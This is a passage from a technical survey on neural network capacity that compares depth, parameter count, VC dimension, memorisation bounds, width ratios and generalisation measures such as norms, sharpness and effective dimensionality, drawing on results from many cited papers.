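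The exponential solutions are also fragile. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of the sawtooth network, most of its pieces disappeared. The slope of the function after k tents is 2^k, so at k = 20 a change of one millionth in the input moves the output from one extreme to the other. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures a function's complexity by the size of the weights used to represent it instead of the number of units, and finds that depth then has no benefit for the sawtooth. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, note that the stability of a deep solution can worsen exponentially with depth, but for one class of smooth functions they construct deep networks whose stability worsens only linearly.

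Training could in principle move a network from its random initial weights towards the extreme cases. Hanin and Rolnick tested this by training fully connected networks on MNIST and counting the regions exactly along lines through the input space. The count started close to the number of units, fell slightly early in training and then rose again. It stayed close to its starting value, although all the networks reached 95% to 98% accuracy on the test set.

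Classifying digits may not require many regions, so Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, also tested tasks on which more regions would clearly help. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 units to memorise random yes-or-no labels for random points in a plane. For two inputs, their theory predicts about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. The network began with about that many, and memorising more points increased the number only by a small constant factor. None of the learning rates or initial weight scales they tried changed this. Training failed at the largest number of points. They conclude that the usefulness of depth "may lie more in its effect on optimization than on expressivity".

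This evidence seems decisive against the claim that deep networks in practice have exponentially many regions, but it is less informative about whether depth matters. The networks tested were small, and the theorem requires gradients to stay moderate, which training does not guarantee. The theorem also excludes networks with shared weights, such as looped ones. Two networks with the same number of regions can compute very different functions, and depth may affect which arrangements of regions are easy to reach. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, adds that in some of these experiments shallow networks had slightly more regions than deep ones.

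### Whether training can find deep functions

Even if a task calls for a function that only deep networks can express compactly, training still has to find that function. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, studied this problem using fractals, which have the same repeated structure as the tent function. A simple example is the Cantor set, which is made by starting with an interval and removing the middle third of every remaining interval in each round. The network has to classify points as inside or outside the set. A deep network can fold all the copies of the pattern on top of each other, one round at a time, so its parameter count grows only linearly with the number of rounds, while a shallow network needs exponentially many units.

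The outcome of training depends on where the negative examples lie. If they all lie in the gaps from the last of 20 rounds, all the data sit inside the intervals left after 19 rounds, which together cover less than 0.05% of the original interval. A threshold placed uniformly at random has about a 1 in 2,200 chance of falling in any of them. If no thresholds fall there, the network is linear on each tiny interval and cannot separate its middle third from the rest. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that in this situation the gradient is zero with high probability, so gradient descent makes no progress and the error stays at one half, even when the network has enough layers to represent the answer perfectly.

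They conjectured that the pattern is general, and Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) proved a version of it in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*. Under technical conditions on the initial weights and the inputs, gradient descent on a deep network can learn a family of functions only if three-layer networks can approximate it at least weakly, meaning slightly better than a constant guess. Three-layer networks cannot do this for Telgarsky's sawtooth, so under these conditions gradient descent cannot learn it at any depth.

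The exponential separations are of limited use in explaining why deep networks work, because training cannot find the functions with the largest gap between deep and shallow networks. Depth can still help on tasks that a shallow network already does fairly well. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz found such a case by spreading the negative examples evenly over all five levels of a two-dimensional fractal. When trained on 50,000 examples, deeper networks were more accurate and made better use of their parameters, and a wide enough network of depth 5 classified almost every example correctly. Accuracy dropped sharply as they shifted the negative examples towards the finest details.

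Other evidence suggests that shallow networks can sometimes learn the same functions as deep ones. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2013) trained networks with a single hidden layer to copy the outputs of deep models on speech and image recognition, and the copies performed about as well as the deep models. The paper concludes that, for a given number of parameters, depth may make learning easier without always being essential.

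### Tasks built from steps

Defenders of depth also argue, without relying on the exponential claims, that real tasks are built from successive steps. In a picture, edges form shapes and shapes form objects, and a sentence has to be parsed before anyone can answer a question about it. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* gives this as the intuitive explanation for the advantage of deep networks, whose layers mirror such structure by building increasingly abstract representations. On this account, real tasks resemble the evenly spread fractal, where a shallow network gets the broad outline and each added layer improves the detail.

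This is plausible, but it is a claim about the world that no theorem about ReLU networks can establish. Describing a task as a series of steps also doesn't prove that the steps are necessary. The parity problem, for example, is to decide whether the number of 1s in a list of d bits is odd. The obvious method goes through the list and flips a tally at each 1, which takes d steps. Yet Eldan and Shamir point out that a two-layer network of width about d solves it. Unit i switches on when at least i of the bits are 1s, and the output layer adds the units with alternating signs, so three 1s give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 and four give 0. The case for depth therefore has to rest on tasks where no such shortcut exists or training does not find one. Tasks with many reasoning steps are the natural candidates.

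### Predictions for a fixed budget

The depth view mainly predicts that, of two networks with the same P, the deeper and narrower one should fit more and do better on new data. The advantage should be largest on tasks with many dependent steps and end when the layers become too narrow to carry the information the task needs. Unlike the storage argument, the depth view also predicts that running shared layers more times can help, since the looped tent gains pieces with every pass.

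Szymanski, McCane and Albert (2018), in *The effect of the choice of neural network depth and breadth*, argue directly for depth when parameter counts are equal. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of h units has up to h! equivalent arrangements. In wide layers, more parameter settings therefore produce the same function. Szymanski et al. compared two networks with 12 parameters each, one with a single hidden layer of four units and one with two hidden layers of two. When every parameter was either 1 or −1, the shallow ReLU network produced 41 distinct functions and the deeper one 147.

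The effect shrinks at realistic sizes. A layer of 1,000 units can be arranged in 1000! ways that compute the same function, which is a loss of about 8,500 bits. With 1,000 inputs, the layer's parameters hold about 32 million bits at 32-bit precision, so the duplicates waste less than 0.03% of them.

Even the sceptics' count, from Hanin and Rolnick, favours the deeper of two networks with the same P, because the deeper network is narrower and has more units. Going from 4 layers of width 1,024 to 16 layers of width 512 keeps P at about 4.2 million but doubles the number of units from 4,096 to 8,192, so the typical number of pieces along a line should double too. At fixed P, this number should grow roughly as the square root of depth.

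## The case for combining depth and parameters

For ReLU networks, the standard theoretical measure of representational capacity grows roughly as depth times parameter count, so estimating it requires both numbers. Other results use the ratio of depth to width, or take the number of training examples into account, to describe how a network behaves as it learns.

### VC dimension

A class of classifiers shatters a set of points if it can give them every possible yes-or-no labelling, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it can shatter.

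Take a single unit with one input, which outputs 1 when wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise. It can shatter the points x = 1 and x = 2:

- labels 0, 0: w = 0, b = −1
- labels 1, 1: w = 0, b = 1
- labels 0, 1: w = 1, b = −1.5
- labels 1, 0: w = −1, b = 1.5

A linear threshold unit with one input can shatter two points but not three, because wx + b changes sign at most once and so never gives the labels 0, 1, 0. Its VC dimension is therefore 2, the same as its number of parameters. A unit with two inputs has three parameters and VC dimension 3. It can shatter the corners of a triangle but not three points on one line, which is enough because the definition requires only one shattered set of that size.

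VC dimension matters for generalisation because, when the training examples far outnumber it, training error is close to test error for every function in the class at once. Modern networks rarely have enough examples for this worst-case guarantee to apply.

### Depth times parameters

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, found the VC dimension of ReLU networks almost exactly. The largest VC dimension that P parameters in L layers can achieve lies between

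c · P L log(P/L) and C · P L log P

where c and C are constants that do not depend on the network. In practice L is far smaller than P, so the two logarithms are nearly equal and the bounds agree up to a constant factor. At a fixed parameter count, doubling the depth roughly doubles the largest possible VC dimension. For threshold units, by contrast, it is of order P log P at any depth.

The upper bound comes from a layer-by-layer count like the one for threshold units. For n fixed inputs, Bartlett and colleagues divide the space of all possible settings of the P parameters into regions in which no unit switches on or off for any of the inputs. Each layer splits the existing regions further, and the number of new pieces grows roughly as n raised to the number of parameters that affect that layer's sums.

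With threshold units, a layer's sums within a region depend only on that layer's own weights. An active ReLU, however, outputs its actual sum, which still varies with its weights, so sums in the second layer depend on the weights of two layers, and sums in the third on the weights of three. With three layers of 100 parameters each, the exponents are 100, 200 and 300, which add up to 600, compared with 300 for threshold units. With L equal layers, the total is P(L + 1)/2. As with threshold units, n can therefore exceed the total by at most a logarithmic factor.

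A weight counts once for its own layer and once for every later layer, so weights near the input count most. Bartlett and colleagues therefore define an effective depth, which is the sum of the exponents divided by P. It ranges from about 1, when most parameters are near the output, to about L, when most are near the input. The clothing classifier with hidden layers of 500, 300 and 60 units has an effective depth of 3.66 out of a possible 4, because most of its parameters are in the first layer.

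Reaching the upper limit takes a very unusual network. In a construction by Bartlett and colleagues, each input names a row and a column in a table with 10,000 rows and 100 columns, and every cell holds an arbitrary 0 or 1. The network has one weight per row, whose 100 binary digits are the labels in that row. The first layer selects the row's weight, later layers extract its digits one at a time, and the final layers output the digit for the requested column. By their formula, a network with 503 layers and 13,202 parameters, counting only the connections it uses, can shatter all 1,000,000 cells. Extracting four digits at a time reduces the depth to 128 layers but raises the parameter count to 16,652.

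Bartlett and colleagues also prove that a network with L layers and P parameters can extract at most about L log(P/L) digits from a single number. Its VC dimension is therefore roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the number of digits it can extract from each one.

### Memorising any dataset

Shattering requires only one favourable set of points, such as the cells of that table. Memorisation is more demanding, because the same architecture must be able to fit every dataset of a given kind. If the points can be anywhere, fitting n of them takes a number of parameters proportional to n, whatever the depth.

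Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that a mild condition on the data removes this limit. The points must lie within a fixed distance of the origin and at least some distance δ apart, and the labels must come from a finite set. Then, for any depth L up to √n, a ReLU network can fit all n points with about n/L parameters, up to logarithmic factors in n, 1/δ and the number of classes. The result also requires the input dimension to be at most roughly √n. The VC bound implies that networks of the same depth cannot do this with far fewer parameters.

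At the greatest depth, the network first projects the points onto a line while keeping them apart. It divides them into about √n groups of neighbours and looks up two very long numbers for the group that contains the input, one listing the positions of the group's points and the other listing their labels. Layers based on the tent function then read out the positions one by one, compare each with the input and return the label of the match. For a smaller depth L, Vardi and colleagues split the data into n/L² parts of L² points each and place one such narrow network for each part side by side.

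For n = 1,000,000, ignoring logarithms and constants, this gives:

| Depth L | Narrow networks side by side | Points in each | P | Bits needed per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The constants matter a lot at this scale. With a million points, each group holds about 224 of them, and recording one position takes at least 44 bits. Even if the network could read one bit per layer, it would need almost 10,000 layers. Layers of width 12 have up to 156 parameters each, so the total could exceed 1.5 million. The theorem describes how the parameter count grows with n, and the savings appear only for much larger datasets.

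### Counting the bits

A network that fits a million arbitrary labels with 1,000 parameters is consistent with the storage argument for parameter counting, because it holds the million bits in far fewer but much longer numbers.

Vardi and colleagues make this precise. Suppose each weight takes B bits, and specifying which two units it connects takes at most 2 log₂P more. There are then at most 2^(P(B + 2 log₂P)) different networks. Shattering n points takes 2ⁿ different functions, so

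n ≤ P(B + 2 log₂P)

With P = 1,000 parameters and n = 1,000,000 points, each weight needs about 980 bits. Conversely, if each weight has B bits, about n/B parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can provably memorise n separated points, for B up to √n.

With 32-bit weights, the storage argument limits the VC dimension to 32P at any depth, so fitting a million arbitrary labels takes at least 31,250 parameters. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the factor of L in the VC bound can help only up to about 32 layers, the depth at which the network can use every bit of its weights. The trained transformers that Allen-Zhu and Li and Morris and colleagues measured stored about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, far below the 32-bit limit. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training can find solutions with fewer parameters than examples.

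On real hardware, therefore, extra depth mostly changes how much of a fixed store the network can use.

### How the spacing of the data changes the measure

Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, worked out how the required size depends on the distance between points. In a fully connected network P is of order W²L, so W²L² is the same measure as depth times parameters, and W²L is parameter count alone. Their assumptions are:

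- n points lie in the unit ball of a space whose dimension stays fixed as n grows
- every two points are at least δ apart
- each label is one of C values
- a ReLU network of width W and depth L must be able to fit every such dataset exactly

They construct networks for which W²L² log W is at most of order n(log(1/δ) + log C). The consequences depend on the data:

| Data | Size required |
|---|---|
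| 1/δ and C both grow as powers of n | W²L² of order n |
| log(1/δ) at least proportional to n | W²L of order n |
| Labels can be any real numbers in an interval | W²L of order n, whatever the spacing |

The first row also requires the width to grow as a power of n. If the number of classes stays small, the upper and lower bounds still match up to a logarithmic factor.

Closely spaced points require more parameters because the network has to store their positions as well as their labels. Locating a point among positions δ apart takes about log(1/δ) bits. Once the spacing is extremely small, each point requires about as many bits as one parameter can usefully store, so the network needs about one parameter per point and extra depth no longer reduces the total. At intermediate spacings, the parameter count P for n points and C classes must be at least of order log(1/δ) + √(n log C), until this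 bound reaches n. For a million points with two classes, raising log(1/δ) to 10,000 increases the minimum from about 1,000 parameters to about 11,000.

Fitting arbitrary real-valued labels exactly on n inputs requires at least n parameters. As a network's P parameters vary, its outputs on those inputs trace out a set with at most P dimensions, which cannot fill the n-dimensional space of possible labels if P is less than n.

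The extreme spacing in the second row does not occur in ordinary data. The smallest positive number in the standard 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so log(1/δ) cannot exceed about 103. For a million points, a spacing of e⁻ⁿ would be about 10 to the power −434,000. Labels stored in 32 bits also take finitely many values. Depth times parameters is therefore the right measure for real datasets, but the networks that reach that capacity need weights with far more than 32 bits.

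Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations*, finds a similar product when a network has fewer adjustable numbers than weights. A fixed linear formula with constant offsets sets the P weights from M adjustable numbers. Sharing weights between layers, as looped networks do, is one such formula. For functions of d inputs between 0 and 1 whose slope never exceeds 1, the best achievable worst-case error is of order (PM)^(−1/d) when M is at most P. The error therefore depends on both the weight count and how many adjustable numbers there are. With one input and 10,000 weights, 10,000 adjustable numbers give an error of order 10⁻⁸, and 100 give 10⁻⁶. This result also assumes exact real arithmetic, so that one adjustable number can hold a long string of bits.

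### Depth divided by width

The ratio L/W measures how much randomly initialised networks of the same shape differ from one another and how they start to learn. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021), based on research with Boris Hanin, starts from the limit of infinitely wide layers at a fixed depth. In this limit, each unit sums infinitely many random signals, so the signal strength is the same in every initialisation. Training becomes a linear problem, and the hidden layers keep their initial representations, so the network cannot learn new features of its inputs.

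A real layer with W units deviates from this limit by an amount of order 1/W. These deviations accumulate from layer to layer, so after L layers the total is of order L/W. Roberts and Yaida calculate the total for networks whose initial weights are scaled to keep the average signal strength steady across layers. Across random initialisations, the relative variance of the signal strength at the last layer is about 5L/W for ReLU units and about 2L/(3W) for units that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. Ten ReLU layers of width 1,000 give 0.05, so the signal strength typically varies by about 22% from one initialisation to another. Fifty layers of width 100 give 2.5, which is too large for the approximation to hold.

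When L/W is close to zero, the network behaves almost like an infinitely wide one, however many layers it has. When the ratio is small but not negligible, units within a layer influence one another and the network can learn representations. When it is large, the outcome depends so heavily on the random starting weights that the network becomes chaotic and hard to train.

This leads Roberts and Yaida to argue for an intermediate optimum. They estimate it from the mutual information between two halves of a layer, a measure of how much the signals in one half reveal about those in the other. At initialisation this grows as (L/W)² at first, but the next term in the calculation is negative. For a layer of k units the maximum is at

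L/W = 4 / ((20 + 3k) ν)

where ν is 5 for ReLU and 2/3 for tanh. For an output layer of ten units and hidden layers of width 1,000, the best depth is 16 layers with ReLU and 120 with tanh.

Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, increase the optimal depth. If each layer adds its input, multiplied by a factor γ, to its output, ν for ReLU falls to (1 − γ²)(5 − γ²). When γ² = 0.9, ν is 0.41, and the best depth in the same example rises from 16 layers to about 195. The calculation does not cover ordinary residual networks, which use γ = 1, because no initial weight scale then keeps the signal steady without additional normalisation.

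The existence of an optimum is more convincing than its exact location. The estimate applies to untrained networks, and the book does not include the experiments used to check its formulas. At the calculated maximum, the negative term is two thirds the size of the positive one, so the omitted terms could shift the peak considerably.

### Depth, data and width in one number

Hanin and Zlokapa (2022), in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, include the amount of training data in the ratio. They study networks without non-linear functions, so extra layers add no representational capacity. Any effect of depth must therefore come from changing which function the network learns.

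Their networks have one output and more inputs than training examples, so many linear functions fit the data exactly. They use Bayesian inference instead of gradient descent, starting from a probability distribution over weights and keeping only the settings that fit every example. The data fix the network's predictions in the directions that the training inputs span. In all other directions its predictions are guesses, and the only open question is how large they should be.

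When depth, width and the number of examples are all large, but depth and the number of examples are both small compared with width, the answer depends on a single quantity:

λ = L n / W

Suppose the squared length of the true coefficient vector is estimated at 4 from the data but set at 1 in the starting distribution. By Hanin and Zlokapa's formula, a network with λ near 0 uses a value close to 1. The value rises to 2.22 at λ = 1, 3.55 at λ = 10 and 3.95 at λ = 100. With 1,000 examples and a width of 10,000, λ = 1 corresponds to 10 hidden layers and λ = 10 to 100. Doubling the depth has the same effect on λ as doubling the number of examples.

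In this setting, deeper networks are always better if every dataset uses the same starting distribution. But a shallow network makes the same predictions as a very deep one if its starting scale is tuned to the data.

### Different quantities

These combinations are not competing estimates of one thing. PL concerns how many labellings a network could produce under some setting of its parameters, L/W concerns how networks of the same shape vary before training, and Ln/W concerns how strongly the data shape a linear network's guesses in unfamiliar directions. They respond differently to the same change in architecture:

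| Change | PL | L/W | Ln/W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the depth, narrow the layers to keep P constant | ×2 | ×2.8 | ×2.8 |
| Double the width | ×4 | ×0.5 | ×0.5 |
| Double both depth and width | ×16 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Double the number of examples | unchanged | unchanged | ×2 |

The VC bound and Roberts and Yaida's account also give different predictions for adding layers at a fixed parameter count. Under the VC bound, each extra layer should let a network fit more arbitrary labels, until the precision of the weights becomes the limit. On Roberts and Yaida's account, performance should peak at a moderate depth and then decline, and residual connections should move the peak to deeper networks.

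## The case against measuring capacity by size

Training does not change a network's depth or parameter count, or any measure computed from these two alone. Critics of size measures argue that such numbers cannot explain generalisation, because the same network can do well on new data after training on one dataset and no better than chance after training on another. They instead measure properties of the solution that training finds, such as the size of its weights, the number of directions in which the loss rises steeply around it, or how much it can be compressed without losing accuracy.

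### One network, true and random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, made the argument with the random-label test that Arpit and colleagues later adopted. They trained the same networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random ones. Two networks were convolutional (a small Inception and a small AlexNet), and two were fully connected, with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. Without explicit regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting, such as penalties on large weights), all four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

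| Network | P | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Consider what this does to a guarantee of the form

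test error ≤ training error + C

where C depends only on the architecture and the number of examples. Bounds from VC dimension have this form, and they hold for every source of data, including one that hands out labels at random. On the random labels, Inception had no training error and a test error of about 90%, so C must be at least 0.9. But C has the same value when the labels are true, so the guarantee then allows a test error of 90% as well. The actual error was 14%. Any formula made from P, L, W and n runs into the same problem.

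Rademacher complexity, a more flexible measure, also gives a trivial generalisation bound for a class of functions that can fit nearly every random labelling. It is the average score that the best function in a class achieves when matching random labels of +1 and −1 on the actual inputs, so such a class scores close to 1, the maximum.

Memorising a dataset also takes few parameters by modern standards. Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The network projects all inputs onto one line, which takes d weights, and gives each of n units its own threshold just before one of the points. Each successive point along the line activates one more unit, whose output weight can be set to fit that point's label without changing the outputs for earlier points. For CIFAR-10 this is 103,072 weights,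 less than a tenth as many as the smallest network in the table has.

Zhang and colleagues found that regularisation plays a modest part in helping large networks generalise. Random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights together raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. With the weight penalty, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted the random labels perfectly, though AlexNet did not.

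The experiment rules out worst-case guarantees that depend on the architecture alone. Architecture still matters, since the Inception network beat the fully connected ones by more than 33 percentage points at a similar parameter count. Parameter count can also still predict test loss within one family of models on one kind of data, as it does in the scaling laws.

### The size of the weights

In the 1990s Peter Bartlett argued that the size of a network's weights matters more for generalisation than their number. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the support vector machine, a linear classifier that chooses the separating plane farthest from the nearest data point. Linear classifiers on p inputs have a VC dimension of p, so a bound based on parameter count gets worse with every added input. A second bound uses only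 the number of examples and the ratio of the data's radius to the distance between the plane and the nearest point. If that distance is a tenth of the radius, the ratio is 10, whether the classifier has 100 inputs or a million.

For networks, the usual measure is the sum of the squares of all weights, which can stay the same while the network grows. A ReLU unit with an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 1 computes ReLU(x), and its squared weights add up to 2. A hundred units with input and output weights of 0.1 together compute the same function, because each contributes 0.1 × ReLU(0.1x) = 0.01 × ReLU(x). Their squared weights also add up to 2, although the network has 100 times as many parameters.

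In *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024) build on this with the "representation cost" of a function at depth L. This is the smallest sum of squared weights, divided by L, among ReLU networks of that depth and any width that compute the function. For depth-3 networks with a representation cost of at most M, they use earlier norm-based results to show that the generalisation gap with n training examples is at most of order M³/√n, regardless of width. But doubling M means that the same guarantee needs 64 times as many examples.

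*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, the 2021 republication of the random-label paper, points out that Bartlett's original theorem covers sigmoid units and does not carry over to ReLU networks. It also gives an example in which the norm fails to predict test error. A linear model on top of a fixed transformation of the MNIST digits can fit every training label, and the smallest-norm fit has a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. With a different preprocessing step, the smallest norm rises to 390 but the test error falls to 0.6%. The two norms may not be comparable, since the models describe the images with different features and their norms are therefore on different scales, but this also means that norms cannot settle which of two quite different models will generalise better.

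### Effective dimensionality

If a model predicts with the sum of 1,000 parameters, the data can determine only the sum, and the model behaves as if it had one parameter. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revive an older statistical measure, effective dimensionality, that counts only the combinations of parameters that the data determine.

The calculation starts from the Hessian, the P × P matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at the trained weights. Each of its eigenvalues, e, is the curvature of the loss along one direction in the space of parameters. Where e is large, a small step raises the loss sharply, so the data fix the weights tightly in that direction. Where e is near zero, the weights can move without affecting the loss. With a positive constant z, the effective dimensionality is the sum over all eigenvalues of

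e / (e + z)

A direction counts as almost 1 when its eigenvalue e is far above z, and as almost 0 when e is far below z. With z = 1, a three-parameter model with eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01 has an effective dimensionality of 0.990 + 0.500 + 0.010 = 1.50.

Maddox and colleagues checked the interpretation on a classifier with 2,181 parameters. Moving the weights a distance of about 10 along the 500 flattest directions changed none of the predicted labels, while moving them 0.1 along the three steepest directions substantially changed the boundary between the classes.

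They then trained convolutional networks of many widths and depths on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. Among networks with the same number of parameters, wide, shallow ones fitted the training images but had a higher test loss and effective dimensionality than deeper ones. Effective dimensionality, which is calculated from training data alone, had a correlation of 0.93 with test loss and 0.95 with test error among networks with a training loss below 0.1. It also followed the test loss of networks that differed only in width, including the range where test loss rises before falling again. Maddox and colleagues conclude that depth helps a network compress the data. They use effective dimensionality instead of parameter count to predict test performance, but it still depends partly on depth.

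The same experiments are also a reason for caution, because a high correlation within one family of networks is evidently not hard to obtain. The path norm, a rival measure, is calculated by squaring every weight, running an input of all ones through the network and taking the square root of the summed outputs. It correlated with test loss at only 0.80, but its logarithm reached 0.98, slightly better than effective dimensionality. However, Maddox and colleagues tried the logarithm only after the plain version had done poorly, and they warn that it is sensitive to the details of the experiment.

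A deeper problem is that the Hessian depends on a network's parameterisation as well as the function it computes. For example, a single unit with input weight a and output weight b can be trained to output 1 on the input 1, with half the squared error as the loss. Any positive a and b with ab = 1 solve the task and give the same function. At such a solution the Hessian has one non-zero eigenvalue, a² + b². With z = 1, the effective dimensionality is 0.67 for a = b = 1 and 0.99 for a = 10 and b = 0.1. The measure is therefore unsuitable for ranking, say, a convolutional network against a transformer, and Maddox and colleagues compare only models with the same parameterisation.

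### Compression and the learning coefficient

Compressibility is a third way to measure a solution. Suppose that a code chosen before training can describe the trained network in B bits. At most 2^B networks have such a description, and a standard counting argument shows that, with 99% probability, the test error of every one of them exceeds its training error by at most

√((B ln 2 + ln 100) / 2n)

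With 50,000 examples, writing out Inception's 1.65 million weights at 32 bits each gives a bound of about 19, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A description of 2,000 bits would give a bound of 0.12. A network that has memorised random labels cannot have a short description, because 50,000 random choices among ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, which is enough to push the bound above 1. The length of the compressed description therefore differs between the two cases even when the parameter count is the same. Maddox and colleagues mention work from 2018 that used compression to obtain non-trivial guarantees for networks on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs.

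Wang, Wang and Ziyin (2026) prove in *Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks* that fully connected networks with smooth activation functions are often far wider than their function requires. They treat a hidden layer's contribution to the next layer as a function of the network's input and take its Taylor expansion around zero. If two layers' contributions have the same derivatives at zero up to order k, they are almost equal on a small enough region around zero. With d inputs there are only (d + k)!/(d! k!) such derivatives, so one can keep that many units, recompute their outgoing weights with linear algebra and drop the rest. The width needed for an error of ε grows like (log(1/ε))^d, regardless of the layer's original width.

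One test used five trained networks, each with three hidden layers of 512 units, that had learned a smooth function of two inputs. At least three of the five could be narrowed to 28 units per layer or fewer while their squared error stayed within 5% of the original. At a width of 28, a network has about 1,700 parameters instead of 527,000, or 304 times fewer.

A network with only two inputs is an easy case. Wang and colleagues cite estimates that common image datasets vary in roughly 10 to 50 independent ways, and matching five orders of derivatives for such data would take between a thousand and a million units per layer. The theorem also excludes ReLU, and its constants depend on the size of the trained weights, so the original width can still matter indirectly. The compressed network always keeps the depth of the original, but this doesn't prove that every layer is necessary. Wang and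 colleagues note that language models can lose entire layers and keep most of their abilities.

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory defines a related quantity, the learning coefficient λ. As ε shrinks, the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. In an ordinary statistical model λ equals P/2, but in neural networks it is usually lower because many settings compute the same function. In the example with weights a and b, λ is 1/2 at both solutions, so unlike the Hessian, it does not depend on which weights represent the function. For a Bayesian learner with many examples, the expected excess test loss is about λ/n. But researchers know exact values of λ only for simple models, and for large networks they have to estimate it by sampling settings near the trained one. The λ/n rule also describes an average over many parameter settings, whereas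 ordinary training produces a single network.

### Large tests of the measures

Many measures had been proposed, but most had been tested by their own inventors on a few models. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. The main set had 2,187 networks for CIFAR-10, covering every combination of three values for each of seven settings: depth, width, batch size, learning rate, weight penalty, optimiser and dropout (switching off random units during training). They trained every network to the same low training loss.

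Each measure's score reflects how often it ranked pairs of networks in the same order as their generalisation gaps. A score of 1 means the orders always agree, −1 means they are always reversed, and 0 is the score expected by chance. Because a measure can score well overall by tracking one influential setting, a second score uses only pairs that differ in a single setting and averages the results over the seven settings.

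| Measure | Only depth varies | Only width varies | All pairs | Average over settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | −0.91 | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| VC dimension bound | −0.91 | −0.17 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Spectral norm bound | −0.91 | −0.24 | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Path norm | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The spectral norm bound is based mainly on how much each layer can stretch its input, multiplied over all layers. In the version shown, sharpness is high when a small change to the weights, relative to their size, can raise the training error to 10%.

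Parameter count and VC dimension rank the networks in the wrong order. A score of −0.91 means that the deeper network had the smaller gap in about 95% of comparisons, despite having more parameters. The wider network had the smaller gap in only about 59%. Parameter count does not easily explain this difference, since it grew about 16-fold from the narrowest to the widest networks but only about sixfold from the shallowest to the deepest. However, the experiment did not completely isolate depth, because each block also halves the image resolution, so a network with two blocks ends with a much finer grid than one with eight.

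Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that ranked networks by depth alone, guessing whenever depths were equal, would score 0.36 over all pairs but only 0.11 on average over the settings. The path norm's overall score is close to 0.36, so a respectable overall score may reflect little more than depth. Sharpness scores positively on all seven settings, which is a stricter test.

Dziugaite and colleagues thought even this test was too lenient, because an average can hide complete failures. They compared 24 measures on 1.6 million pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. In each comparison the two networks differed in one setting, with ten random seeds for each, and they judged each measure by its worst comparison. Each of the 24 predicted the wrong direction for every seed in at least one comparison.

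When only depth changed, none of the measures predicted generalisation on CIFAR-10 much better than chance on average, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found several that did well. One likely reason is that most of the earlier networks used dropout and these did not. For width, only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a difference in generalisation larger than the noise, so there was often nothing to predict. This was because all the networks already had far more parameters than they needed. Sharpness and path norms remain useful for comparing networks from one family under one training recipe, but neither test supports any of these measures as a general replacement for size.

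### Why uniform bounds can fail

VC bounds and norm bounds hold for every function in a set at once, an approach called uniform convergence. A natural way to tighten such a bound is to shrink the set to only the functions that training produces.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, showed that uniform convergence bounds can fail even when they cover the smallest possible set of classifiers. They constructed problems, for linear classifiers and for neural networks, in which gradient descent reaches a test error below some small ε. They then counted only the classifiers that gradient descent outputs and that have such a low test error, but the uniform bound on the gap between training and test error was still larger than 1 − ε. For ε = 1%, the bound allows a gap of 99 percentage points for classifiers that are right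 99% of the time.

A uniform bound has to cover mismatched pairs of classifiers and training sets. Suppose a classifier has fitted the random noise in its training set. Another, equally likely set may contain the opposite noise, and the classifier can misclassify every point in it while still doing well on fresh data, where the noise mostly cancels out. The gap between training and test error for this pair is close to 1, although training on the second set would never have produced that classifier.

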